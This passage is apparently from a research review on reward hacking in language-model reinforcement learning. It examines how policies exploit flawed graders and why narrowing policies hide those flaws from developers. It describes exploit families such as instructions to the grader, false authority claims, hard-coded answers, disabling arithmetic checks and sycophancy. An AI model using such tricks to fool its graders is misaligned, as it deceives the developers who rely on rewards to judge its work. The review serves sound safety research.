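To test this, Lyu and colleagues needed exploits that were common enough to matter, but their policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, rarely produced any on its own. They used 14 families of exploit, 13 from the static probes of Huang and colleagues and one from *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), which studies very short inputs that language-model judges accept as correct answers. The families include empty symbols, random text, false claims of authority and instructions addressed to the grader.

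The researchers first measured false-positive rates by showing seven graders a fixed example of each exploit family, or fresh random text for the random-text family, on 471 problems. Next they set the propensities by fine-tuning three versions of the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, some of which they replaced with exploits. Each family made up 0.3% of the examples for one version, 1.2% for another and 4.0% for the third. These shares did not depend on how readily the graders accepted a family, so a readily accepted exploit could be rarer than a less accepted one. Finally, they sampled each version 4,000 times on each set of problems to measure the propensities it had actually acquired, and recorded their predictions before training.

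Lyu and colleagues did 36 main runs of 300 steps each. Twenty-four combined four graders, three versions of the policy, and a hard and an easy pool of problems. Nine more tested three further graders on hard problems, and three were controls whose policy had seen no seeded exploits. They counted a family as exploited once its accepted errors, as a share of evaluation outputs, had risen by at least five percentage points at two evaluations in a row.

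Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 runs. The table shows how well three scores, all known before training, predicted it. For the 24 core runs, the last column gives the chance that a randomly chosen exploited family has a higher score than a randomly chosen unexploited one. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Score | First exploited family ranked top | Exploited ranked above unexploited |
|---|---|---|
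| Exposure | 12 of 12 runs | 0.974 |
| False-positive rate | 6 of 12 runs | 0.937 |
| Propensity | 2 of 12 runs | 0.847 |

In five of the 12 runs, the first exploited family had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest propensity. The false-positive rate does nearly as well as exposure in the last column, probably because it already rules out the many families that a grader almost never accepts. It is much worse at predicting which of the remaining families is exploited first. Ordinary accuracy, measured on the policy's own answers, scored 0.379, which is worse than guessing.

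The 12 successful runs all started from the same three versions of the policy, so they are not 12 independent tests. Exploits also filled about a quarter of the fine-tuning data, far more than one would expect in practice. Six further runs address both concerns. Each started from its own version of the policy and had only two seeded families, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. Lyu and colleagues chose each pair so that one family had the higher exposure and the other had either the higher false-positive rate (four runs) or the higher propensity (two runs). The family with the higher exposure won all six, each time within the range of steps they had predicted. If each starting policy is counted once, the winner ranked first on exposure for all nine, on propensity for four and on the false-positive rate for two.

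In four other runs, the researchers imitated a repair by repeating earlier runs with a rule that rejected one family outright. In two of them, the rule blocked the family with the highest false-positive rate in a static probe, and the policy still exploited the earlier winner first. In the other two, the rule blocked the earlier winner, and a different family spread only 10 steps later than the original had in one run and 20 steps later in the other. Exposure correctly predicted three of the four winners, and the false-positive rate predicted none.

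All of this concerns one small policy, integer-answer mathematics and exploits that researchers already knew about. The detectors recognized only the 14 families, so a larger policy could find an exploit they would miss.

### Runs that look clean

Without seeding, only 19 of 174,760 responses from the starting policy belonged to any of the 14 families, about one in 9,200. At 256 outputs per step, that makes at most

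256 × 19 / 174,760 ≈ 0.028

rewarded exploits per step, even if the grader accepted every one. A 300-step run would contain about eight. In the main runs, the families that did spread had each collected between 234 and 804 rewards beforehand. At a constant 0.028 per step, even 234 would take some 8,400 steps. Long runs do last that long (DeepSeek-R1-Zero's had 10,400 steps), but the experiments that researchers use to compare graders are usually much shorter.

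Lyu and colleagues also ran the unseeded policy against the fine-tuned verifier from Huang and colleagues' study, a grader they knew to be exploitable. It accepted a lone symbol as the answer on 63% of the probe problems, and the policy exploited it every time in the seeded runs on hard problems. With the unseeded policy, the grader appeared sound because only 5 of the 76,800 training samples belonged to any exploit family, and no exploit spread. These families could have added at most 0.0065 percentage points to the on-policy error rate. Someone who examined 200 outputs from the run would have had about a 1.3% chance of seeing an exploit.

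The three control runs allow the closest comparison, because each used the same grader, problems and random seed as a seeded run. The fine-tuning data differed only in whether some correct answers had been replaced with exploits. The policy exploited the grader in all three seeded runs and in none of the controls. The grader was the same in both, so the lack of exploitation in the controls was due to how rarely the policy produced the exploits.

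Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a newer and larger model, rejected nearly everything in the audit except one family, which it accepted 84.7% of the time. Lyu and colleagues predicted that the policy would not exploit this serious flaw within 300 steps where that family had the lowest dose, and it did not.

Their experiment also helps explain Huang and colleagues' puzzling results. With the policy held fixed, the fine-tuned verifier was exploited on hard problems in all three seeds and the original model in one. The original model accepted the lone symbol on only 13% of problems, so the policy had to produce an exploit more often before it earned enough reward to spread. In the seed where the policy exploited the original model, the top exposure exceeded 1.92 rewarded exploits per step, the lowest value at which any family spread in the main runs. In the other two seeds, it stayed below that level. The original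 model therefore went unexploited in the earlier study partly because of the policy it graded.

### When a worse flaw comes second, or never appears

Exposure before training predicts which flaw the policy will exploit first. What happens next depends on whether the policy keeps producing the other exploits. Two of the runs with only two seeded families show this, and both used the same grader and seeding shares.

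| | False claims of authority | Unsupported assertions of correctness |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 61% | 90% |
| Exposure, first run | 3.33 | 1.35 |
| Spread in first run | Step 60 | Never |
| Exposure, second run | 3.37 | 0.89 |
| Spread in second run | Step 50 | Step 70 |

GRPO rewards an output for beating its group's average, so what counts is how the false-positive rate f compares with q, the share of outputs in the group that the grader accepts. The expected advantage of a sampled exploit is roughly

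(f − q) / √(q(1 − q)).

At the start q was about 0.22, which gives an advantage of 0.94 for claims of authority and 1.64 for unsupported assertions. Unsupported assertions had the larger advantage, but in the first run the policy produced claims of authority 3.6 times as often. Multiplying advantage by propensity, as in the earlier logit rule for approaches A and B, gives 0.020 for claims of authority and 0.010 for unsupported assertions, so claims of authority grew faster.

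As they fill the groups, q approaches their own acceptance rate of 0.61, and their advantage shrinks toward zero. An unsupported assertion still has an expected advantage of about 0.59 at that point, so it can displace them if the policy samples it. In the second run, this happened within 20 steps. In the first run, the policy had stopped producing unsupported assertions by then, so it never learned that the grader accepted them 90% of the time. Anyone who judged the grader by that run would miss the flaw too.

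This is only one run, but it is among the most direct examples of the confound in the literature. The policy narrowed and a serious flaw disappeared from the record, although the grader had not changed. The exposures measured beforehand would not have predicted which run would hide the flaw, because unsupported assertions started with a higher exposure in the run where they vanished. Chance in the early sampling probably determined which run hid the flaw.

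Later takeovers occurred in six runs in total. In each, the second family had a higher false-positive rate than the first, as the formula implies. If a run continues long enough, the policy may therefore shift from flaws that are easy to find to flaws that the grader rewards more reliably, as long as it still samples the latter.

### Prompt difficulty

All the exploitation in Lyu and colleagues' runs occurred on hard problems. The starting model succeeded in about 17% of its attempts in the hard pool and 76% in the easy one. In 7 of the 12 pairs of runs that differed only in the problem pool, the policy exploited the grader on hard problems but not on easy ones. Some families with exposures as high as 9.4 did not spread on easy problems.

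The arithmetic of group advantages explains much of this. In a group of eight, an accepted output receives an advantage of

√(7(1 − q) / (8q)).

The 7/8 appears because the training software uses the sample standard deviation, which makes these values about 6% smaller than those in the first worked example of a GRPO step. An exploit that is the only accepted output in its group gets an advantage of 2.47. If the grader also accepts five correct answers, the exploit's advantage falls to 0.54. In the first ten steps, the exploitable graders accepted 19% to 23% of outputs on hard problems and 61% to 67% on easy ones, so an accepted exploit's advantage was about 2.6 times as large on hard problems.

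Exploits that the grader sometimes rejects do even worse on easy problems. If the grader accepts an exploit half the time, its expected advantage is +0.71 when q is 0.21, so training makes it more common, but −0.29 when q is 0.64, so training makes it rarer. One of the failed predictions in the runs with a blocked family has the same cause. The grader accepted the predicted winner 30% of the time and the starting policy's outputs as a whole 26% of the time, so that exploit had almost no advantage.

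It seems to follow that a grader can look more robust simply because the policy gets better at the task, though Lyu and colleagues did not test this. As correct answers become more common, q rises above the false-positive rates of more flaws, and training starts to suppress exploits it would have reinforced earlier. A later batch of harder problems could reverse this. The two pools also came from different mixtures of sources, so difficulty may not account for the whole gap.

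The effect of difficulty also depends on the form of the reward. In Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a 1-billion-parameter model had to write short texts that met stated constraints. The reward combined a task score with a hidden bonus for using one arbitrary word. Half of the outputs contained the word after 38 steps when the task was practically impossible, after 47 when the model could do it perfectly from the start, and after 77 when it was moderately hard and the model was still improving.

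An easy task sped up exploitation in those experiments but prevented it in Lyu and colleagues' runs. The results are consistent because the rewards differed. Prime Intellect added its bonus to the task score, so when every output in a group had full marks on the task, only the word made their rewards differ. Under Lyu and colleagues' reward of 1 or 0, an exploit can at best tie with a correct answer.

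### Planted flaws that no policy found

In most studies, a run without exploitation doesn't show whether the grader had a flaw. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted the flaws themselves, so they knew the flaws were there. In their training environment, CHERRL, one language-model judge scores the quality of a response and another checks it for a chosen feature unrelated to quality. If the feature is present, the reward rises by 0.5. The researchers planted a preference for each of four features in each of two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions, and trained Qwen3-4B separately in all eight settings. The table gives the step at which exploitation began.

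| Planted preference | Instructions | Health questions |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words | 116 | 91 |
| Phrases of blessing | None | 68 |
| Self-praise | 478 | 460 |
| A set format | 301 | None |

The policy never exploited the judge's planted preference for blessings during the instruction-following run, but on the other task it exploited that preference faster than any other planted one. Someone who saw only the instruction-following run might have concluded that the judge had no such bias.

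Wang and colleagues hypothesize that blessings are rare in replies to instructions and that rigid formats are rare in answers to medical questions, so the policy would have needed far more steps to find them. They leave this to future work. In a separate test, they asked Qwen3-4B outright for each feature, and it produced blessings in 98.67% of trials and the set format in 66%, which suggests that the problem was not a simple lack of ability, at least for blessings.

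Their analysis of the six other settings suggests a second possible cause. For the first 60 steps, they computed the ratio of the odds of seeing the feature in successful responses to the odds in unsuccessful ones. Within each task, exploitation began earlier where this odds ratio was higher. For health questions, it was 1.02 for blessings (exploited from step 68), 0.91 for particular words (step 91) and 0.57 for self-praise (step 460). The reward for quality favors features that tend to accompany good answers, so a feature that accompanies poor ones is harder to reinforce. Either rarity or a poor match with good answers could explain why the policy did not exploit the two remaining biases.

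A policy can still learn to exploit a flaw that it rarely produces at first. In another set of Prime Intellect's experiments, the model wrote stories about an ancient forest, and each run rewarded a different word.

| How often the word appeared at first | Steps until half the stories contained it |
|---|---|
| 7.81% | 11 |
| 1.56% | 18 |
| 0.47% | 44 |
| 0.31% | 45 |
| 0.16% | More than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |

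With 128 outputs per step, a word that appears in 0.16% of stories earns the bonus about once every five steps. That was enough for the word to reach almost half of all stories by the end of the run. Prime Intellect concludes that rare exploits are learned slowly but are not safe. The lowest frequencies are uncertain, though. All the percentages match counts out of 640, which suggests that the rarest word appeared only once before training.

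An exposure of 0.2 was thus enough here, while no family below 1.92 spread in Lyu and colleagues' main runs. The settings differ in many ways, including the learning rate (10⁻⁴ in one and 10⁻⁶ in the other), so a safe level of exposure found under one training recipe does not carry over to another. Anyone who claims that a flaw is too rare to matter has to specify the recipe and the number of steps.

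### Why the starting rate does not fix the onset

Exposure is useful for comparing the flaws of one grader within a run, but it is a weaker guide to when different policies or recipes will start exploiting a flaw. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) reports 325 reinforcement learning runs on programming problems, covering 33 recipes and two sizes of Qwen3 model. In one environment, the policy could earn full reward by supplying its own tests that its program passed, and in the other by writing code that worked only on the examples in the prompt. The paper defines onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled outputs were exploits.

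A policy that often exploited the flaw before training sometimes took considerably longer to reach onset than one that had rarely exploited it. The time of onset also changed when Deng and colleagues kept the same starting policy but varied the learning rate, the order of the problems or the number of outputs per problem. More outputs per problem tended to make onset earlier, as expected from the N in the exposure formula. Presenting easy problems first also led to an earlier onset than many other orders. The researchers suggest that this order leaves the hard problems for later, when there are few correct answers to compete with an exploit.

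Chance also affects when exploitation begins. Deng and colleagues repeated a recipe ten times and used the median onset of five runs to predict that of the other five. The prediction was off by 23.5% on average, so a single run without exploitation is weak evidence even about the recipe that produced it.

Their simulator did better, with an average error of 11.3% on eight recipes it had not seen. For every training problem, it tracks the probabilities of a correct answer, an exploit and anything else. At each simulated step it draws outputs from these probabilities and updates them with effects learned from real runs, including the effect that a rewarded exploit on one problem has on the others. One recipe with a low learning rate had an error of exactly zero, probably because exploitation never reached 50% there, and this makes the average look somewhat better than it should. The simulator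 was still useful for choosing a recipe. With its help, the researchers designed and selected four problem orders that delayed onset by 96.6% on average compared with four ordinary ones.

In the environment with visible examples, most programs that passed only those examples were honest but faulty attempts. Programs with hard-coded answers were much rarer, yet they came to dominate training. Both kinds earned full reward, so exposure alone would not predict this. It may have happened because hard-coding works on any problem, so each reward for it also makes it more likely on other problems, whereas a particular bug helps only on the problem where it occurs. If so, a rare exploit that generalizes can be more dangerous than its starting exposure suggests.

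Model families may differ in how easily a habit of exploiting spreads from one problem to the next. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes an environment with about 750 programming problems and 26 types of exploit, in which reinforcement learning produced less exploitation than the researchers had expected. They suspect that Qwen 3 models tend not to carry the habit over. In their supervised fine-tuning experiments, the GPT-OSS models did so much more readily. The environment had the same 26 weaknesses whichever model trained in it, and a test with a single model family would have made it look safer than it was.

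### When the policy collapses onto an exploit

Narrowing can instead make a flaw impossible to overlook. Kumar and Arunachalam (2026), in *Learning to Present*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to produce slide presentations by calling 14 software tools. One tool, which reviews the slides made so far, reported success whatever state the presentation was in, and every successful tool call earned a reward of 0.01. Tools that did real work could fail, and failure lowered the reward.

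After 200 steps the model completed 95.8% of its presentations. By step 300 it completed none, and at step 1,000 it called the review tool on all 35 turns, made no slides and earned a total reward of 0.35. Over the same run, the average training reward rose from −0.95 in the first 50 steps to about −0.1 after step 500.

Rewards still varied considerably around step 300, which Kumar and Arunachalam at first took as a sign of healthy variety. They then found that the policy made two productive calls and repeated the review for the remaining 33 turns, and they attribute the variation to leftover behavior of the base model. They blame the collapse on the reward itself, the lack of a penalty for drifting from the original model, and the use of only two outputs per group, which reduces every advantage to +1 or −1.

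From a collapse of this sort, developers learn a great deal about one flaw but hardly anything about the rest of the grader, because a policy that spends every turn on one tool no longer tests how the reward treats the other 13. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports a similar concentration in a setting where models could tamper with the files that checked their arithmetic. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning exploited the setup in up to about 96% of its outputs, always by disabling the check. A 3-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning alone peaked at about 60% and instead changed the target number to match its own expression. The models differ in size as well as training, so the comparison cannot show what caused the difference, but it does show that two policies can expose different weaknesses in the same setup. A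 developer who had seen only one of the runs would have had reason to repair only one of the weaknesses.

Training can also reveal flaws that static probes miss. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* began with a training run in which a 7-billion-parameter policy collapsed against a Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judge. The policy's outputs after the collapse led the researchers to study systematically which trivial inputs such judges accept. Huang and colleagues' probes had fooled the same judge model in only about 1.2% of attempts, but they gave the judge different instructions and did not include the family of exploits that the later experiments borrowed from *One Token*.

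Even a run that ends in collapse usually reveals only one or two flaws. Lyu and colleagues describe exploitation in their experiments as winner-take-all because once one family spreads, it crowds out the others. Each affected run yielded one or two exploited families, even when the grader readily accepted several more. Developers who fix the flaw they have seen and retrain from the start may soon find the next one, as happened within 10 or 20 extra steps when a rule blocked the previously dominant family. If they instead continue training the collapsed policy, it may no longer produce the outputs that would reveal the remaining flaws.

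## Retraining a grader on the outputs of a narrowing policy

Co-training lets developers repair flaws that a policy finds in its grader during the run. The policy samples outputs, a trusted source labels some of them, the grader learns from the labels, and the policy trains against the updated grader. But the labels cover only what the policy currently produces. If the policy narrows, the grader's on-policy error rate can fall while its errors on other outputs remain.

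One good reason to keep updating a grader is that a frozen one may reject fewer wrong answers as its policy improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier whose rejection rate for wrong answers fell from 68% to 17% when a stronger model wrote them. They note, though, that nobody has directly measured how many more exploitable errors a frozen grader makes as the policy improves during reinforcement learning.

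### Two rounds of retraining

*Cooper* has a typical loop. The policy answers a batch of questions and takes a GRPO step, and then the reward model R takes a step of its own to reduce

−log σ( R(correct solution) − R(wrong solution) ),

where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the reward model scores the correct solution well above the wrong one. A rule-based check picks the correct solution from the policy's own outputs and confirms that the other solution is wrong. Once the policy stops writing a certain kind of correct solution, the reward model therefore gets no new examples of it.

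To see how this affects a grader's errors, suppose a prompt has one correct kind of output and three wrong kinds, A, B and C, and the grader at first accepts all four. In each round, someone gold-labels 50 outputs. Assume, generously, that one labeled example of a wrong kind teaches the grader to reject that kind permanently. The policy then trains against the updated grader, using the simple logit rule described earlier, until the rejected kinds together make up 1% of the policy's outputs.

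| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50% | 98.9% |
| Wrong, kind A | 40% | 0.6% |
| Wrong, kind B | 9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong, kind C | 1% | 0.11% |
| Chance that 50 labels include C | 39% | 5.5% |

The first 50 labels almost certainly include A and B but probably miss C. If they miss C, the updated grader rejects A and B but still accepts C every time. The repair lowers the on-policy error rate from 50% to 1%, and the subsequent change in the policy lowers it to 0.11%. C becomes rarer even though the grader rewards every instance of it, because correct answers are 50 times as common.

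In the second round, the labels will probably miss C again. If so, the grader does not change, and the developers record a second very low error rate. Finding one example of C now takes nearly 900 labels on average, up from about 100 at the start. A policy that produced all four kinds equally often would have an error rate of 75% with the original grader and 25% with the updated one. The grader did improve, but much less than the fall from 50% to 0.11% suggests.

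In a real grader, judgments share parameters, so learning to reject A might also make the grader reject C, or it might spoil judgments that were right before. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) describes a mild case of the second effect, in which a reward model trained only on comparisons between newer and older policies got slightly worse. The paper suggests that mixing in data from the start of training prevents this forgetting.

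Retraining can also overcorrect a grader. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) tested a learned verifier on 40 tasks with an automated search that proposed 16 changes at each step and kept the highest-scoring one. When the verifier was frozen, the search settled within about 15 steps on programs that the verifier overrated by 0.037, and their true reward stayed at 0.178. When the verifier was retrained each round on the true results of the programs the search had reached, it ended up underrating those programs by 0.101, and the true reward rose to 0.297. The same search reached 0.869 with a sound verifier. The paper attributes the remaining gap to the learned verifier's simple design, so errors on programs the search never visited are only one possible cause.

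### A policy trained to fool the grader

An ordinary policy earns the same reward for a correct answer as for an error the grader accepts, so training does not specifically push it toward errors. Early research on "prover-verifier games", in which one model is trained to convince another, found that such a policy is a weak test of the grader. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021) reports that verifiers trained alongside fully cooperative provers were easy to deceive. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), a later version for language models, adds a "sneaky" prover trained to get wrong solutions accepted. It defines a sound verifier only in terms of sneaky provers from the same model family as the helpful one.

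Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, applied this idea to the reward models used for general conversation, where no rule can confirm that a response is bad. Their method, Adv-RM, uses disagreement between two reward models as a substitute. It trains an adversarial policy to maximize

R₁(x, y) − λ · R₂(x, y),

where R₁ is the reward model under attack, R₂ is a second reward model, and λ is a weight of 8 to 12. This reward applies only if R₁ scores the response above the average for ordinary responses to the same prompt. Otherwise the adversary gets a much lower reward. The best outputs for the adversary are therefore ones that R₁ likes and R₂ strongly dislikes.

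In their main experiment, Bukharin and colleagues built both reward models on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and varied only the random order of the training data. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold labels. An attack succeeded if the target reward model preferred the adversarial response to a comparison response and the gold model preferred the comparison. For contrast, they also trained an ordinary policy against the target for three times as long as was best for its quality, which should encourage reward hacking. They then repeated the attack on three leading reward models, with human annotators as judges.

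| Reward model under attack | Fooled by the over-optimized policy | Fooled by the adversarial policy |
|---|---|---|
| 8-billion-parameter model, 128 prompts | 8.3% | 99.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 20% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 23.6% | 83.0% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 17.7% | 78.9% |

The comparison on the 8-billion-parameter model somewhat favors the adversary, which made four attempts per prompt, with the researchers keeping the one that produced the most disagreement, but that can hardly explain a gap this large. Under a stricter criterion, which required a gold score far below average, the rates were 2.9% for the over-optimized policy and 92.9% for the adversary. Bukharin and colleagues noticed that the over-optimized policy often wrote good responses with minor quirks, such as too much formatting, so part of its low rate reflects real quality. They did not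 measure how varied either policy's outputs were. The experiment shows that a grader's apparent robustness depends heavily on the policy, but it does not establish that narrowing is the cause.

The measured attack success rate also depended on the source of the gold labels. Llama 405B labeled only 24% of the attacks on the 70-billion-parameter reward model as successes, compared with 83% for the human annotators. Bukharin and colleagues point out that adversarial text may fool a language-model judge as well.

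### When the attack stops working

The second half of Adv-RM uses the successful attacks as training data. It pairs each adversarial response, marked as rejected, with an above-average response from the original model, marked as preferred. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 such pairs to the original preference data, trained a new reward model from scratch, and then attacked the new model. After two rounds the attack no longer succeeded, and they stopped there.

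The failed attack alone does not distinguish between two explanations. The reward model may have become robust, at least against worthless text of the kind an adversary can find. Each round trained the attack afresh against the current reward model, so memorizing old examples would not be enough to explain the failure. Alternatively, the adversary may have stopped finding new kinds of errors even though some remained. It started from the same Llama model and was trained on the same objective each time, so it may have kept searching the same region until no errors were left there.

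Later training gives some independent evidence for the first reading. According to judges not used in training, ordinary policies kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps with the retrained reward model as with a conventional one. These policies were not trained to find disagreement between reward models, so the retraining helped against a different kind of pressure. But they too started from the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and a policy from another family might produce text that neither they nor the adversary produced. In the experiment with a gold reward model, the best policy was only slightly better than before, and most of the benefit came from training going wrong later. Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, hardly changed, at 84.0% compared with 83.3%.

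Bukharin and colleagues found weak transfer of attacks involving the Skywork reward model and none between the two Nemotron models, each of which overrated a different kind of bad text. If errors are that specific, attacks on one reward model are weak evidence about the errors of another, including a new one trained from scratch on the enlarged data. The fresh attack in every round is therefore important, and the final reward model's safety depends heavily on how widely the last adversary searched.

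The adversary seems not to have searched very widely. Downstream results were best with about 1,000 adversarial pairs and got worse with more. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the adversarial data lacked variety and that the reward model overfitted to it. They did not test this, but it would be unsurprising, because the adversary was trained with reinforcement learning, which tends to narrow any policy. If they are right, the confound applies to the adversary too, and its attacks may fail because it has collapsed onto a few tricks that the reward model has learned to detect.

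The objective also discourages the adversary from producing errors that both reward models share. Suppose λ is 10 and scores are in standard deviations from the mean. The adversary's reward for a bad response is 2 + 20 = 22 if R₁ scores it at +2 and R₂ at −2, but 2 − 20 = −18 if both score it at +2. The later filtering step keeps only responses with unusually high disagreement, so it would discard any shared errors that remained. Bukharin and colleagues list the method's failure to find shared errors among its limitations.

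A later comparison suggests that it matters. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model against several kinds of reward model and measured sycophancy (giving up correct answers when the user disagrees) and gaming of programming tests.

| Training | Sycophancy | Test gaming |
|---|---|---|
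| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 3.8% |
| Ordinary reward model | 67.6% | 56.9% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 36.4% |
| Reward model retrained once on Beigi and colleagues' own attacks | 43.1% | 32.3% |
| Their full method | 36.4% | 18.4% |

Adversarial retraining removed much of the exploitation, but an ordinary policy still gamed the tests in more than a third of cases. Beigi and colleagues attribute the remaining gaming to biases that both reward models in Adv-RM had learned from the same data. This explanation is consistent with the arithmetic above, but their experiment did not isolate the effect of those biases.

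In their own method, Beigi and colleagues train a "Hacker" policy against a fixed reward model, along with an "Auditor" that learns to recognize exploits from the reward model's internal activity. The Auditor then scales down the reward for suspicious responses while the final policy trains. They call a retrained reward model a one-time fix that a policy can eventually get around, but they freeze the Auditor during this last stage, arguing that the Hacker has already put it under more pressure than ordinary training will. This argument again relies on the failure of a single adversary.

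The results suggest that Adv-RM's reward models became more robust to the text its adversary could produce, but they are much weaker evidence that few errors remained. The procedure took about three times as much computing time as ordinary training, which helps explain why researchers run only one adversary per round.

### Graders that collapse along with the policy

In schemes without gold labels, narrowing can damage the grader as well as hide its flaws. For example, test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) samples many answers to a problem and rewards those that match the most common one, so the grader is in effect a vote among the policy's own outputs.

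The vote can produce mostly correct rewards even when the winning answer is wrong. Suppose 30% of the outputs agree on a wrong answer and the other 70% give different wrong answers. The vote wrongly rewards the 30% but correctly rejects the rest, so 70% of the rewards are correct. If training raises agreement on the wrong answer to 95%, only 5% are correct. *CoVerRL* calls this the consensus trap. In a TTRL run on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the share of correct rewards fell from about 95% to 80% as the outputs became more alike, while the accuracy of the winning answers stayed at around 70%. Discarding problems with little agreement did not help in the long run, because agreement soon became high across problems.

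*CoVerRL*'s remedy is to train the same model both to generate answers and to check the winning ones by reasoning through them. A first attempt, which combined TTRL with an existing self-checking method called PAG, failed on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The verifier came to reject almost every answer, so its recognition of correct answers dropped almost to zero while its recognition of wrong answers rose to nearly 100%. The model's final accuracy then fell from about 45% to almost zero because it kept revising correct answers.

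The paper attributes this to how varied the training examples were. Solutions that reached the most common answer tended to use similar reasoning, while the wrong ones differed greatly from each other. The verifier had little to learn from the positive examples and overfitted to features of the negative ones.

A verifier that rejects every output is useless, but its on-policy error rate is zero if errors are counted only when it accepts an incorrect output. Developers would naturally watch this measure for exploitation, which is a good reason to also track how often a grader accepts correct outputs.

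The final version of *CoVerRL* did not collapse. It trains the verifier on equal numbers of supposedly correct and supposedly wrong solutions, and it replaces PPO with GRPO. Because the comparison changed both at once, the benefit of balancing alone is unclear.

Its verifiers did improve, but by less than the headline figures suggest. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy at judging its own answers to 500 mathematics problems rose from 54.0% to 86.5%. Over the same training, the share of its answers that were right on the first attempt rose from 50.1% to 76.8%, and a verifier that accepted every answer would have had the same accuracy. The margin over that baseline grew from 3.9 to 9.7 percentage points, and the rest of the apparent gain would have come from the policy's improvement alone.

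The paper also tested the verifiers on mathematical solutions from RewardBench, which their own policies had not written. On these, the same model's score rose from 49.7 to 60.9. This gain is about a third as large as the one on its own outputs, although the two tests differ in other ways. In the run on the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the verifier rejected 22% of wrong answers early on and nearly half by the end, so it still accepted about half.

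### Putting variety back into the loop

Balancing the examples, as *CoVerRL* does, equalizes the number of correct and wrong solutions but doesn't make either group more varied. If the policy always solves a problem in the same way, eight correct examples teach the verifier little more than one would. For each problem, *CoVerRL* also takes all its wrong examples from solutions that reach the same answer, the least common one.

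Nunez and Najafirad (2026), in *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests*, remove duplicates directly. In their method, CoVer, one model writes both programs and the tests that check them. Tests sampled from one model tend to use the same few obvious inputs, and Nunez and Najafirad estimate how much this costs with the formula

effective number of tests ≈ k / (1 + (k − 1) · ρ),

where k is the number of tests and ρ is the average correlation between their results. Sixteen tests with a correlation of 0.5 are worth fewer than two independent ones.

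For each problem, CoVer samples 16 programs and 32 tests and runs every program on every test. It then ranks last any tests that are invalid, repeat an input, or pass and fail exactly the same programs as another test, and keeps the top 16. With this pruning, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 35.9% on five programming benchmarks, compared with 34.3% when all 32 tests counted. Two complete training runs of the method differed by 0.6 points, so the modest gain is probably real.

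CoVer also guards against a grader that accepts everything. It rewards a test based on how much information its results give about each program's correctness, as measured by trusted tests. A test that every program passes gives no information, so it gets no reward. When Nunez and Najafirad instead rewarded any test that all correct programs passed, including trivial ones, the average fell to 33.9%.

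Both parts of this method depend on variety among the programs. If all 16 programs are equally correct, no test can earn a reward. If none of them makes a particular unusual mistake, a test that would catch it looks like a duplicate of neighboring tests, and the pruning may drop it. A narrowing policy could therefore cause the pruning to remove tests for mistakes the policy no longer makes. Nunez and Najafirad did not test this inference from their method, but they acknowledge that the verifier learns only from the policy's own programs and may misjudge unfamiliar ones.

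Another approach is to reward variety in the policy. Li, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*, noticed that the lengths of a policy's answers became more uniform before its pass@k fell in training without labels. Their method, TTRL-CoCoV, gives a small bonus to answers whose length is far from the average:

bonus = 0.05 × min( |length − mean length| / standard deviation, 2 ).

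An answer qualifies only if it matches the majority and at least 60% of the samples for that problem agree, because the majority is usually right at that level of agreement. On problems with less than 40% agreement, the model's own verifier chooses the answer to reward.

A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model reached a pass@16 of 47.0% with the bonus and 32.4% without it on the 2025 edition of a mathematics competition. Single-attempt accuracy also improved, from 13.5% to 18.2%. The standard deviation of answer length ended at 1,200 to 1,400 tokens with the bonus and 600 to 800 without it. Length is a crude measure of variety, and a policy could earn the bonus by padding its answers, but the gain in pass@16 suggests at least some of the added variety was useful.

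Updating the verifier mattered about as much. When Li and colleagues froze it, its error rate rose above 35% as the policy changed, and pass@16 on the same competition was 28.8%. But even with an extra penalty for accepting wrong answers, the false-positive ratio of the full method's verifier fell only to about 0.6. The policy had become more varied and accurate while its verifier still accepted many wrong answers.

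Some methods keep old outputs in the grader's training data. In the two-round example, if half of the second round's 50 labels went to outputs saved from the starting policy, the chance of finding C would rise from 5.5% to 24% without adding labels.

*Right in the Right Way* uses such a pool for its discriminator. Half of the model-written examples in each batch come from the most recent outputs, and the other half from a random sample of all outputs so far that passed the task's automatic check. The older examples are meant to keep the discriminator from forgetting old behavior, because the policy could cycle back to that behavior if it did.

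One of its experiments, in the Countdown-Code setting described earlier, shows why that could matter. Tampering with the file that checks the arithmetic rose at around step 30 and then fell to nearly zero, probably because the discriminator had learned to recognize it. The final rate was 1%, compared with over 96% for policies trained without a discriminator. The automatic check was still as easy to fool as at the beginning, so the rate would stay low only if the discriminator could still recognize tampering after the policy had almost stopped doing it. The recent outputs would contain almost no examples, but the random sample would retain some. However, the paper has no run without the pool, so the pool's contribution to the result is unknown.

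Beigi and colleagues did vary the size of their pool, which stores old Hacker outputs that the Auditor still fails to detect.

| Stored outputs | Sycophancy | Test gaming |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 40.7% | 25.0% |
| 500 | 38.4% | 21.5% |
| 1,000 | 36.4% | 18.4% |
| 2,000 | 36.3% | 18.1% |

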